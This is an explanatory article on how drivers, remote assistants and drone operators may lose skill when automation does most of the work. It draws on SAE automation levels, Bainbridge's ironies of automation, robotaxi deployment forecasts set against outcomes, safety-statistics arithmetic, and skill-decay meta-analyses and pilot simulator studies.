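# Loss of human skill when driverless vehicles and drones still need supervision

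## The work that automated vehicles and drones leave to people

Automated vehicles and drones do some or all of their own driving or flying, but most still depend on people. A person may sit behind the wheel and watch the road, send guidance to a car from an office several states away, or steer an aircraft over a radio link. These people get less practice than earlier drivers and pilots did, yet much of their work is handling situations that the machine cannot. Psychologists and engineers have argued since at least the early 1980s about whether people in this position lose the skill they need, and what to do if they do.

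On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The car did all the steering and braking, but a person in Michigan still decided whether it went. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these facts in a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had not yet determined a probable cause. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo car stood still, so the mistake was not unique to remote work, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent had lost a skill.

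### Who drives, who watches, who must respond

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, provides the usual terms for dividing up this work. Its six levels are easiest to understand by asking who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road for hazards, and who must respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker designed it to work.

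| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Must respond when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
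| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

A Level 2 driver must watch throughout and step in without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 driver may stop watching but must react when the car requests it or when something has obviously broken. SAE International explains the difference by comparison with a fire alarm, which a person can notice going off without having monitored it. At Level 4, the system must itself be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder or just in its lane. The person in the driver's seat is therefore a passenger and may sleep.

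The levels describe the intended division of work between person and vehicle. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The person's role is also assigned regardless of what they are actually doing, so someone who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user", the standard's term for the person who must take over. The definition requires that user to be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and so assumes that the person has kept the skill to drive, which is the point in dispute. The levels do not distinguish a driver who is out of practice from one who drove by hand yesterday.

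A Level 4 system can still involve people. Waymo describes the system in the Austin car as Level 4, and the label fits because the agent only gave advice. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures whether a vehicle relies on communication with anyone outside it.

### Five jobs

The driver who supervises a partly automated car is the most familiar case. The car steers and keeps its speed, and the driver watches for whatever the system misses. The driver usually has an ordinary licence and no special training.

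A safety driver in a test vehicle is paid to catch the mistakes of a system that the company intends to run unsupervised once it is finished. SAE International classifies a Level 4 design as Level 4 even during testing, when the test driver has to supervise it. Anyone who relied on the label alone would wrongly conclude that nobody in the car needs to pay attention.

A remote assistant sends advice or approval to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In one example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag, and the assistant tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant gives the car a new path around roadworks. Assistants may also help after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent phoned the emergency services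 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time from outside it. SAE International does not count this as automation, since a human is driving. The remote driver relies on cameras, cannot feel the car's motion, and has to deal with latency, the delay as information travels between vehicle and person. Whether the remote person advises or drives also affects the system's level of automation. A system that relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over the driving when it cannot continue is Level 3, regardless of what its maker calls it.

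The drone operator's job varies more than any of these, and SAE International's levels do not classify it because they apply only to road vehicles. One operator flies a small quadcopter by hand with two thumb sticks. Another enters a route on a screen and watches several aircraft follow it. Large military drones may have a crew who divide the flying and the camera work between them. The word "unmanned" does not distinguish between these arrangements. SAE International likewise objects to using it for cars, because it does not specify whether a remote human or the machine itself is driving.

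These people do not all need the same skills. Manual skills are practised hand-eye control, such as steering, braking or holding an altitude. Cognitive skills are keeping track of the situation, predicting what comes next and diagnosing faults. Supervising drivers, safety drivers, remote drivers and drone operators who may have to fly by hand need both. Remote assistants need only cognitive skills, so a finding that drivers' steering gets worse with disuse would have very little relevance to the agent in Novi.

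### What "deskilling" can mean

Deskilling happens when a person loses a skill because a machine now does the task. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite an example from medicine. After experienced endoscopists had routinely worked with AI assistance, their detection rate for precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other causes could have contributed to the fall, but this is the right kind of evidence for deskilling because it compares the same skill, without the machine, before and after routine use.

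Deskilling of a job is different, because the job itself comes to require less skill, whoever holds it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) used the word in this sense for industrial operators whose work had shrunk to monitoring. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. Elsewhere, operators insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified.

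A worker's skills do not always match what the job requires. A veteran may keep a skill for years in a job that hardly uses it. With automated vehicles, people worry that a person may lose a skill that the job still demands a few times a year, without warning.

Some people never acquire the skill. A teenager might learn to drive in a car that does most of the steering, or a company might hire remote assistants with little driving experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this "never-skilling" and conjectures that it is harder to spot than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with. The paper also cautions that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees,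 and that the gap may do no harm. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, for example, never learned to operate without it and do not need to. For vehicles, the harm likewise depends on whether the old skill is still needed, and that depends on the machine as well as the person.

### Rusty, or out of the loop

Skill decay is the measurable fall in performance after a learned skill goes unused, usually over months or years. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) includes infrequent use in its definition as well as complete disuse, so it covers drivers who still take the wheel occasionally. It also notes that practitioners often play down their own decay, so asking them is a poor way to measure it.

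A supervisor who is out of the loop has temporarily lost track of what the machine and its surroundings are doing, and needs seconds or minutes to catch up. Bainbridge distinguished long-term knowledge, which becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it, from "working storage", the running picture of the current state of the process that an operator builds up while controlling it. She observed that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that picture. Even a skilled operator lacks it when they have to take over at once.

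A driver can be out of the loop without having lost any skill, as when a taxi driver with thirty years' experience looks up from a phone. Practice does not help that driver, who needs an earlier warning, a better display or a reason to keep looking up. It does help someone who has barely steered for a year and who may brake clumsily even while watching the road intently.

Lost skill and inattention both lead to late or ragged takeovers on the road, and a crash report will often fit either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the skill with the automation off from the start, or give the person time to take in the situation before handing over control. If the person still performs worse than they used to, inattention cannot be the only cause.

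### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her five-page paper, she argues from how people learn and remember, drawing support from other researchers' studies rather than an experiment of her own.

The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and automates whatever can be automated. What remains for the operator is whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Broadly, the operator must monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. (Calling someone only moves the problem along, because that person will be out of practice too.)

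People are poorly suited to monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Companies also ask operators to check that an automatic system is working properly, even though they installed it because it does the job better than the operators do.

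Operators who only monitor a process also lose practice at controlling it, and Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, above all the fine judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. A formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner. When the process responds oddly, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was a poor one. Knowledge also deteriorates, because people build it by acting and seeing the results, and a classroom course without practical exercises is a weak substitute.

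Operators take over from the automation because something has gone wrong, so the situation probably calls for unusual actions. They need to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point, but are likely to be less skilled and busier. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

Singh and colleagues have since modeled a version of this mathematically, using a firm that keeps a worker as the fallback for an AI system. They distinguish the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Involving the worker reduces output today, because the AI is better at the task, but it preserves the worker's skill for when the AI fails. Greater reliability makes failures rarer and also gives the worker fewer chances to learn, so the firm's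 incentive to keep the worker involved can be strongest at an intermediate level of reliability. The model is theoretical and uses no measurements from vehicles, but it usefully treats skill loss as partly the employer's choice.

### Where the argument can fail

Several of Bainbridge's steps are claims about the world, and they could be false of a particular machine.

Automation may not eliminate practice. Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in a normal day. A remote assistant who answers requests throughout a shift is practising that job, and a driver who uses partial automation on the motorway may still steer by hand across town. The amount of practice people lose therefore has to be measured. Skills also fade at different speeds, and some don't fade enough to matter. Experiments with pilots have tried to measure how quickly and how far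 skills fade.

The interventions that remain may also be easy. Bainbridge had in mind a process that was already disturbed when the human took over, which fits an aircraft with a failed instrument or a car that hands over control on ice, but not the empty bag. Any licensed driver with a clear view could have answered the question about the school bus. Some loss of skill is acceptable where people can easily handle what the machine cannot.

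The argument depends most on the premise that the machine cannot make itself safe when something goes wrong. Bainbridge made an exception for systems that are simple and cheap to shut down, which she said should shut themselves down. The definition of Level 4 automation includes this exception. She noted that it does not apply to an aircraft in flight, because someone or something has to stabilise it, and the same is true of many drones. She ruled out relying on people for failures that unfold within a few seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, and if that is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built.

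How much disruption a stop causes depends on the street and on how many vehicles stop together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to a company account quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. But the cars also sent a burst of requests for confirmation, which formed a backlog and delayed replies. Some robotaxis blocked others. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of such vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" in which too many cars needed help at once. Assistants with more skill might have cleared the queue a little faster, but the company mainly lacked the capacity to answer. In Austin, by contrast, the car stopped safely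 as designed and committed the violation after a person told it that it could go.

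## How far autonomy has come compared with the forecasts

How much skill a supervisor needs depends on how often the machine fails and whether it can stop safely by itself. For more than a decade, companies have predicted when they would reach specific goals for both. Most of what they promised arrived late or not at all, and the systems that did arrive are more limited than described and still need people. Some sceptics were also wrong.

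### What is on the road

The biggest change has come in ordinary cars. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had partial automation, up from less than 1% ten years earlier, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly survey of electric vehicles. That adds tens of millions of cars a year whose drivers may end up supervising the automation. The agency counts 8,000 robotaxis in about 20 cities in 2025, most of them in China and the United States. The fleet more than doubled that year, but carmakers still sell several thousand partly automated cars a year for every robotaxi in existence.

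Outside China, carmakers are also backing away from Level 3, which lets drivers look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz offered the first such system in 2021. It worked on motorways in parts of Germany and the United States, in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h. It gave drivers ten seconds' warning to take over. In early 2026 the company dropped it from its latest model update and instead offered a Level 2 system, which works on more roads but requires drivers to watch the road at all times. BMW reportedly plans to discontinue its own Level 3 system.

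Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Driverless lorries are at an earlier stage. The IEA dates their first commercial runs on American public roads to 2025 and considers trips between freight depots the most likely early use, because motorway routes are predictable.

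### Tesla at the end of 2026

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software still requires the person at the wheel to monitor the road, and Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026). *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, reports that the system has 1.7 million paying users. Version 15 began reaching North American cars on 21 November. It still requires supervision, although Tesla says it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

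Federal regulators opened an investigation in 2025 into Teslas that ran red lights with their driving software engaged. They initially identified six reports of crashes, four involving injuries. Osmonbekov notes that the investigators want to know whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

Tesla does not yet let any customer's car drive without supervision. In October the company gave a date of the second quarter of 2027, but owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026). The company also plans to sell a few two-seat Cybercabs in December 2026. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so an owner's driving skill won't help when one gets stuck. For now Tesla's staff move stuck cars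 remotely, and the software that would let an owner do it is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Tesla's robotaxis are further along. The service began in June 2025 with employees supervising in the cars, and by December 2026 it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. In October, Lambert described most of the zones as small and said the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles.

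The mileage is less certain. Tesla reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in late October and 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December, but Kothari could not establish whether the second figure includes supervised driving. If it doesn't, the fleet drove about 8 million miles in six weeks, or nearly 150 miles per car per day if all 1,300 cars ran throughout. A busy taxi could drive that far, but the fleet was still growing, so each car would have had to average more. The larger figure is therefore weak evidence of how far the cars have driven unsupervised.

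### The forecasts

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would put a car without a steering wheel or pedals into commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted in the essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In March 2018 Waymo said that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on an ARK Invest podcast in February 2019 that towards the end of 2020 owners would probably be able to fall asleep in their cars and wake up at their destination. That April he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

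Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, told investors in 2021 that it would launch in late 2023. Jeff Bezos of Amazon made the best-known forecast for delivery drones in December 2013, guessing on the television programme *60 Minutes* that they were four or five years away. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

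The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of sceptical predictions, with dates, in January 2018. He expected that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area.

| Forecast | Outcome | Years late | Where it works | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars: Musk, sleeping owners by end of 2020 | Not yet; now promised for spring 2027 (Lambert) | 6 so far | Robotaxi zones only, if it arrives as described | Driver watches throughout |
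| Robotaxis: Musk, over a million in 2020 | About 1,300 (Kothari) | 6 so far | Parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida | Remote staff; safety drivers in the Bay Area |
| Robotaxis: Ford, service in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | Abandoned | Nowhere | Not applicable |
| Robotaxis: Lyft, most rides by 2021 | Not reached; Waymo passed Lyft's share in San Francisco in 2025 (IEA) | 5 so far | Partners' service areas | Human drivers for most rides |
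| Robotaxis: Waymo, up to 20,000 cars by about 2022 | About 4,000; 20,000 planned for end of 2027 (DiMauro) | About 5, if the plan holds | Parts of at least 13 US metropolitan areas | Remote advice |
| Lorries: Aurora, launch in late 2023 | Launched in April 2025 | About 1.5 | Dallas to Houston at launch | Observer back in the driver's seat within weeks |
| Delivery drones: Bezos, 2017 or 2018 | First US customers in December 2022 | 4 to 5 | Two towns at launch | Observers on the ground until 2024 |
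| Military drones: Hicks, thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports | Missed | Varies by type | Varies by type |
| Sceptic: Brooks, no open-choice robotaxi before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | 8 early | Part of the Bay Area | Remote advice |

Aurora has the shortest measurable delay, probably because it made a narrow promise, about one motorway route, only two years ahead. But short-range forecasts can also be wrong. In January 2026 Musk expected European and Chinese approval of the supervised system in February. In December Tesla was still waiting for approval across the European Union and in China, though some European countries had approved the system individually. Much of that delay lay with regulators, so it is weak evidence of how well the software drives. The military row needs similar caution, since Replicator's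 target was a number of machines delivered and did not specify how much each could do without an operator.

Brooks could object that a car which asks people for advice is not fully driverless, but passengers already get the service that the prediction ruled out until 2032. Robotaxis have more clearly overcome an older doubt. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down as rules. They may have been right about the rules, but engineers instead trained software on large amounts of driving data, and robotaxis now make that turn routinely. Doubts remain about cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and the IEA still sees no Level 5 car in prospect.

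### How much ground the cars cover

A launch date does not show how small a service may be. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's operating areas in September. The twelve areas with usable figures total at least 3,900 square kilometres, about the size of Rhode Island. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars on 860 square kilometres, and Phoenix had more than 500 on 900. In October, Waymo announced about 650 more square kilometres across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

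Area is only one part of an operational design domain, so the domain can shrink even when the service area doesn't. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

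Companies can make a system work in more places and conditions by keeping a person in charge. Tesla's supervised software works on most American roads because a driver corrects its mistakes, while Waymo's cars operate without a driver on a tiny fraction of those roads. Mercedes made a similar trade-off when it gave up Level 3. The claim that a system "works almost anywhere" is therefore of little use unless readers also know who must supervise it.

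Europe has moved more slowly. The newspaper Business Recorder described Europe's robotaxi trials in 2026 as seven years behind schedule and mentioned European rules on safety drivers. Outsiders cannot measure well how much human help robotaxis still get, because the companies have refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### Why the last failures take longest

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has one fault that appears every 10,000 miles and another that appears every 100 million. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so its fleet would meet the first fault about 5,000 times a quarter and the second about once every six months. Engineers would have plenty of recordings of the common fault to learn from, but they may have only one of the rare fault, and they can't be sure which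 detail of the scene mattered.

They also have to show that a repair worked. The "rule of three" gives the minimum distance. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one mile, and assume that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving N miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to e^(−pN). To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, set that chance equal to 5%:

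e^(−pN) = 0.05, so pN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/N.

If a fleet drives N miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N per mile. To show that a failure happens less than once per 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without one. At its current pace, Waymo would take six quarters to drive that far. Showing that a more common fault happens less than once per 10,000 miles takes about 30,000 miles without one, which Waymo's fleet covers in a little over an hour.

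A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the company needs about 470 million miles to support the same claim. One hundred million miles is a useful benchmark because American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, published a version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public began using them. Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets now have more than 100 cars. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as far as today's do, the fleet will cover 300 million miles in under four months.

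Miles can be added together only if they are comparable, though, and often they aren't. A new software version may drive differently from the one that built up the record, so a strict count would restart with every major release. Driving on city streets is little evidence of how a car will handle freeway construction zones. Failures also come in clusters because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the three Waymo cars on US 101 were hardly independent trials. Simulation and closed tracks can greatly shorten the work for situations engineers have anticipated, but they help much less with others.

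A small fleet's perfect record is weak evidence of safety. Tesla reported no injuries in its robotaxi service between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If that record covers the nearly 2 million unsupervised miles Tesla had reported by late October, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the injury rate at about 1.5 per million miles. Federal totals for 2023 give an average of about 0.75 people injured per million miles on American roads. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with a service much safer than average or one twice as dangerous.

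The same arithmetic explains why supervisors get so little practice. A partly automated car that made one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles would not be safe to sleep in, since it would make hundreds of these mistakes over the distance in which ordinary driving leads to one fatal crash. Yet someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet such a mistake only about once in eight years. A system can go through many rounds of improvement and still make mistakes too rarely to keep its driver in practice but too often to do without one. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is a competitor with an interest in saying so, and Tesla has since put unsupervised cars on the road in small zones. Still, there is a large gap between a car that seems to need no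 help and one that needs none.

### Disengagements, crashes and requests for help

Disengagements are one of three counts that people often treat as measures of how autonomous a vehicle is. A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over from the system or the system hands over control. The number depends heavily on the driver, because a cautious one will take over many times when nothing would have gone wrong. A company could cut its disengagements by telling its test drivers to wait longer, without changing the software. Disengagements also can't be counted once the vehicle has no test driver.

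Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, but they are rare, they vary in severity, and other road users cause some of them. Tesla's Austin fleet had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Osmonbekov puts that rate at about eight times the American average in federal data. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because human drivers leave many small scrapes unreported. The later report of no injuries is consistent with the crash count, since most low-speed crashes injure nobody and the two counts cover different periods.

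Driverless cars request help when their software is uncertain or when their designers have programmed them to check. During the San Francisco power cut, requests multiplied while the cars were successfully crossing thousands of junctions with no working traffic lights. A car whose software is confident but wrong may drive into a closed lane without requesting help. Fewer requests can therefore mean that a car is more capable or that its software is overconfident, and only crash and violation records can help distinguish the two.

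Crash statistics are also a slow way to detect whether supervising drivers are losing skill. Tesla says that cars using its supervised software have major crashes at one ninth of the American average rate. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures the software and the driver together. As long as the software makes few serious mistakes, drivers who have lost skill will have crash records similar to those of drivers who have kept it.

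## How unused skills fade, and what pilots show

To measure how fast a skill fades, researchers usually train people to a set standard, keep them away from the task for weeks or months, and test them again. Psychologists have done this since the early 1900s, mostly in laboratories and over short gaps. Airline pilots have the job most comparable to supervising vehicles, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers watching an autopilot fly.

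### What makes a skill last

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from about fifty articles. To put very different tests on one scale they used an effect size, d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If d is −1, the average score has dropped to a level that only about 16% of people scored below just after training.

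In the doctoral dissertation *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis for the same period but kept only tasks that people do with their hands or bodies, excluding tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The numbers in brackets show the number of results in each average.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all skills | Tatel: movement skills, scored for accuracy |
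|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | +0.02 (3) under a day; −1.01 (89) from 1 to 7 days | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Each row pools different tasks and different people, so neither column is a forgetting curve. This is why people in the 1998 figures seem to lose more in the second week than in the third month. Half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The safer conclusions are that people lose skill, that long gaps are generally worse, and that movement skills barely decline in the first week.

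The 1998 paper is often cited for a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year. Its abstract gives that figure, but its table of results lists −1.39 for three to six months and −1.27 for more than a year. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person ended up below about 92% of the scores people had achieved just after training. The paper instead describes it as performance at less than 92% of the earlier level, which would be a much smaller drop.

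Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75 across all intervals. The opposite result was plausible, since people can rehearse a mental task in their heads more easily than a physical one. But the analysis left out studies in which people rehearsed, so its cognitive figure applies to skills that people don't practise even in thought. A supervisor who keeps working out what the machine should do next may lose less skill.

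People also lost more when the test conditions changed. Those who took the second test in the same place and in the same way as the first lost 0.94, while those who faced changed conditions lost 2.07. This is the largest difference in the analysis, but the second figure comes from only four results.

Many psychologists consider the most important protection to be overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after first getting it right. A trainee who needs ten attempts to get a task right and then does five more has overlearned it by 50%. For example, soldiers who overlearned how to strip and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but 83% of their results included no information about overlearning, and the rest covered a narrow range.

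The evidence is less clear on whether people forget fixed sequences, such as a pre-flight check, faster than continuous tasks, such as holding a course. Older experiments found that they do. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, but suspected an artefact, because 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks came from cognitive tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, agreed with the older experiments. Steering is a continuous task, so drivers may retain it somewhat better than they retain fixed procedures.

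### Newer estimates

Tatel's main analysis used far more data, with 1,352 results from 457 sources. Movement skills declined by about 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy, and by about 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture of the two. At the rate for accuracy, an average performer falls to roughly the 16th percentile of the original group after nine to twelve months.

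The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), expresses the decline as a share of the gains from training. People lost half of those gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

These averages combine tasks in which skill fades very differently. Most of the variation between results remained after Tatel accounted for the length of the gap in practice. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. Even occasional chances to perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, compared with an average loss of 0.08. Someone who still drives by hand at weekends should therefore lose skill more slowly than someone who has stopped.

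The averages may also understate the loss. In 378 of the results, people did better after the gap than before it, even though they hadn't practised. Many of those gaps were very short, but Tatel also points out that a test often consists of several attempts, so people relearn the skill during the test. Relearning is fast. In one of the earliest studies, a psychologist taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years, and then needed only 11 days of retraining.

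People say you never forget how to ride a bicycle, and a returning cyclist does ride well after an initial wobble, which rarely causes harm. A poor start is more serious in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, Tatel's example, because the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. A person who takes over a vehicle in an emergency also gets no warm-up, so the first attempt is the one to measure, but many studies didn't report it separately.

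### A simple retention curve

A formula makes it easier to see why the type of skill matters so much. Let R be the share of a skill that remains after t months without practice:

R = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of months in which half of the skill disappears. Take a slow-fading skill with a half-life of 48 months and a fast-fading one with a half-life of 6 months. These half-lives are illustrative; they are not measurements of steering, fault diagnosis or anything else. After a year:

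Slow: R = 2^(−12/48) = 2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.84

Fast: R = 2^(−12/6) = 2^(−2) = 0.25

| Months without practice | Slow-fading skill left (h = 48) | Fast-fading skill left (h = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | 94% | 63% |
| 12 | 84% | 25% |
| 24 | 71% | 6% |

Suppose a job requires 80% of the trained level. Rearranging the formula gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h, so the slow-fading skill stays good enough for about 15 months and the fast-fading one for less than two. A yearly refresher would be soon enough for the slow-fading skill but about ten months too late for the fast-fading one.

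On the same curve, a person who overlearns a skill to twice the required level takes one half-life to fall back to that level. That half-life is four years for the slow skill and six months for the fast one.

Real skills may not fade exponentially. Tatel tried curved lines and found no good reason to prefer them to a straight one, at least over the two years of data. The choice matters for long gaps. An exponential curve that loses half of the gains in 6.5 months leaves 20% of them at 15 months, whereas Tatel's straight line leaves about 5%. But a straight line can't continue indefinitely, because it eventually puts people below where they started. The exponential formula is best used to reason about schedules, and somebody has to measure the half-life for each task.

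### Pilots who stopped flying, and pilots who watched

The classic aviation experiment is *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971). They taught two groups to fly an aircraft simulator on instruments, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without practice. People had forgotten a meaningful part of the procedures, the set sequences of steps that a flight requires. Their control of the aircraft had worsened in only some respects, and never enough to matter in operation. This evidence is cleaner than most of what followed because the researchers tested the same people before and after the break, and both kinds of skill went unpracticed for the same four months.

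But airline pilots keep flying, using part of the skill and leaving the rest to the machine, and Mengelkoch's experiment didn't test the effect of this. In *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears (2010) compared how well airline pilots flew by hand with how much flying they had recently done. Pilots with more very recent hand-flying controlled the aircraft better, though good hand-flyers choosing to fly by hand more often could explain some of this correlation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe the weakness that Ebbatson's group saw as "rustiness", with few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

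### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested manual and cognitive flying skills separately. Their subjects were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, mostly in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research centre. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot sat beside them and did routine tasks on request but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

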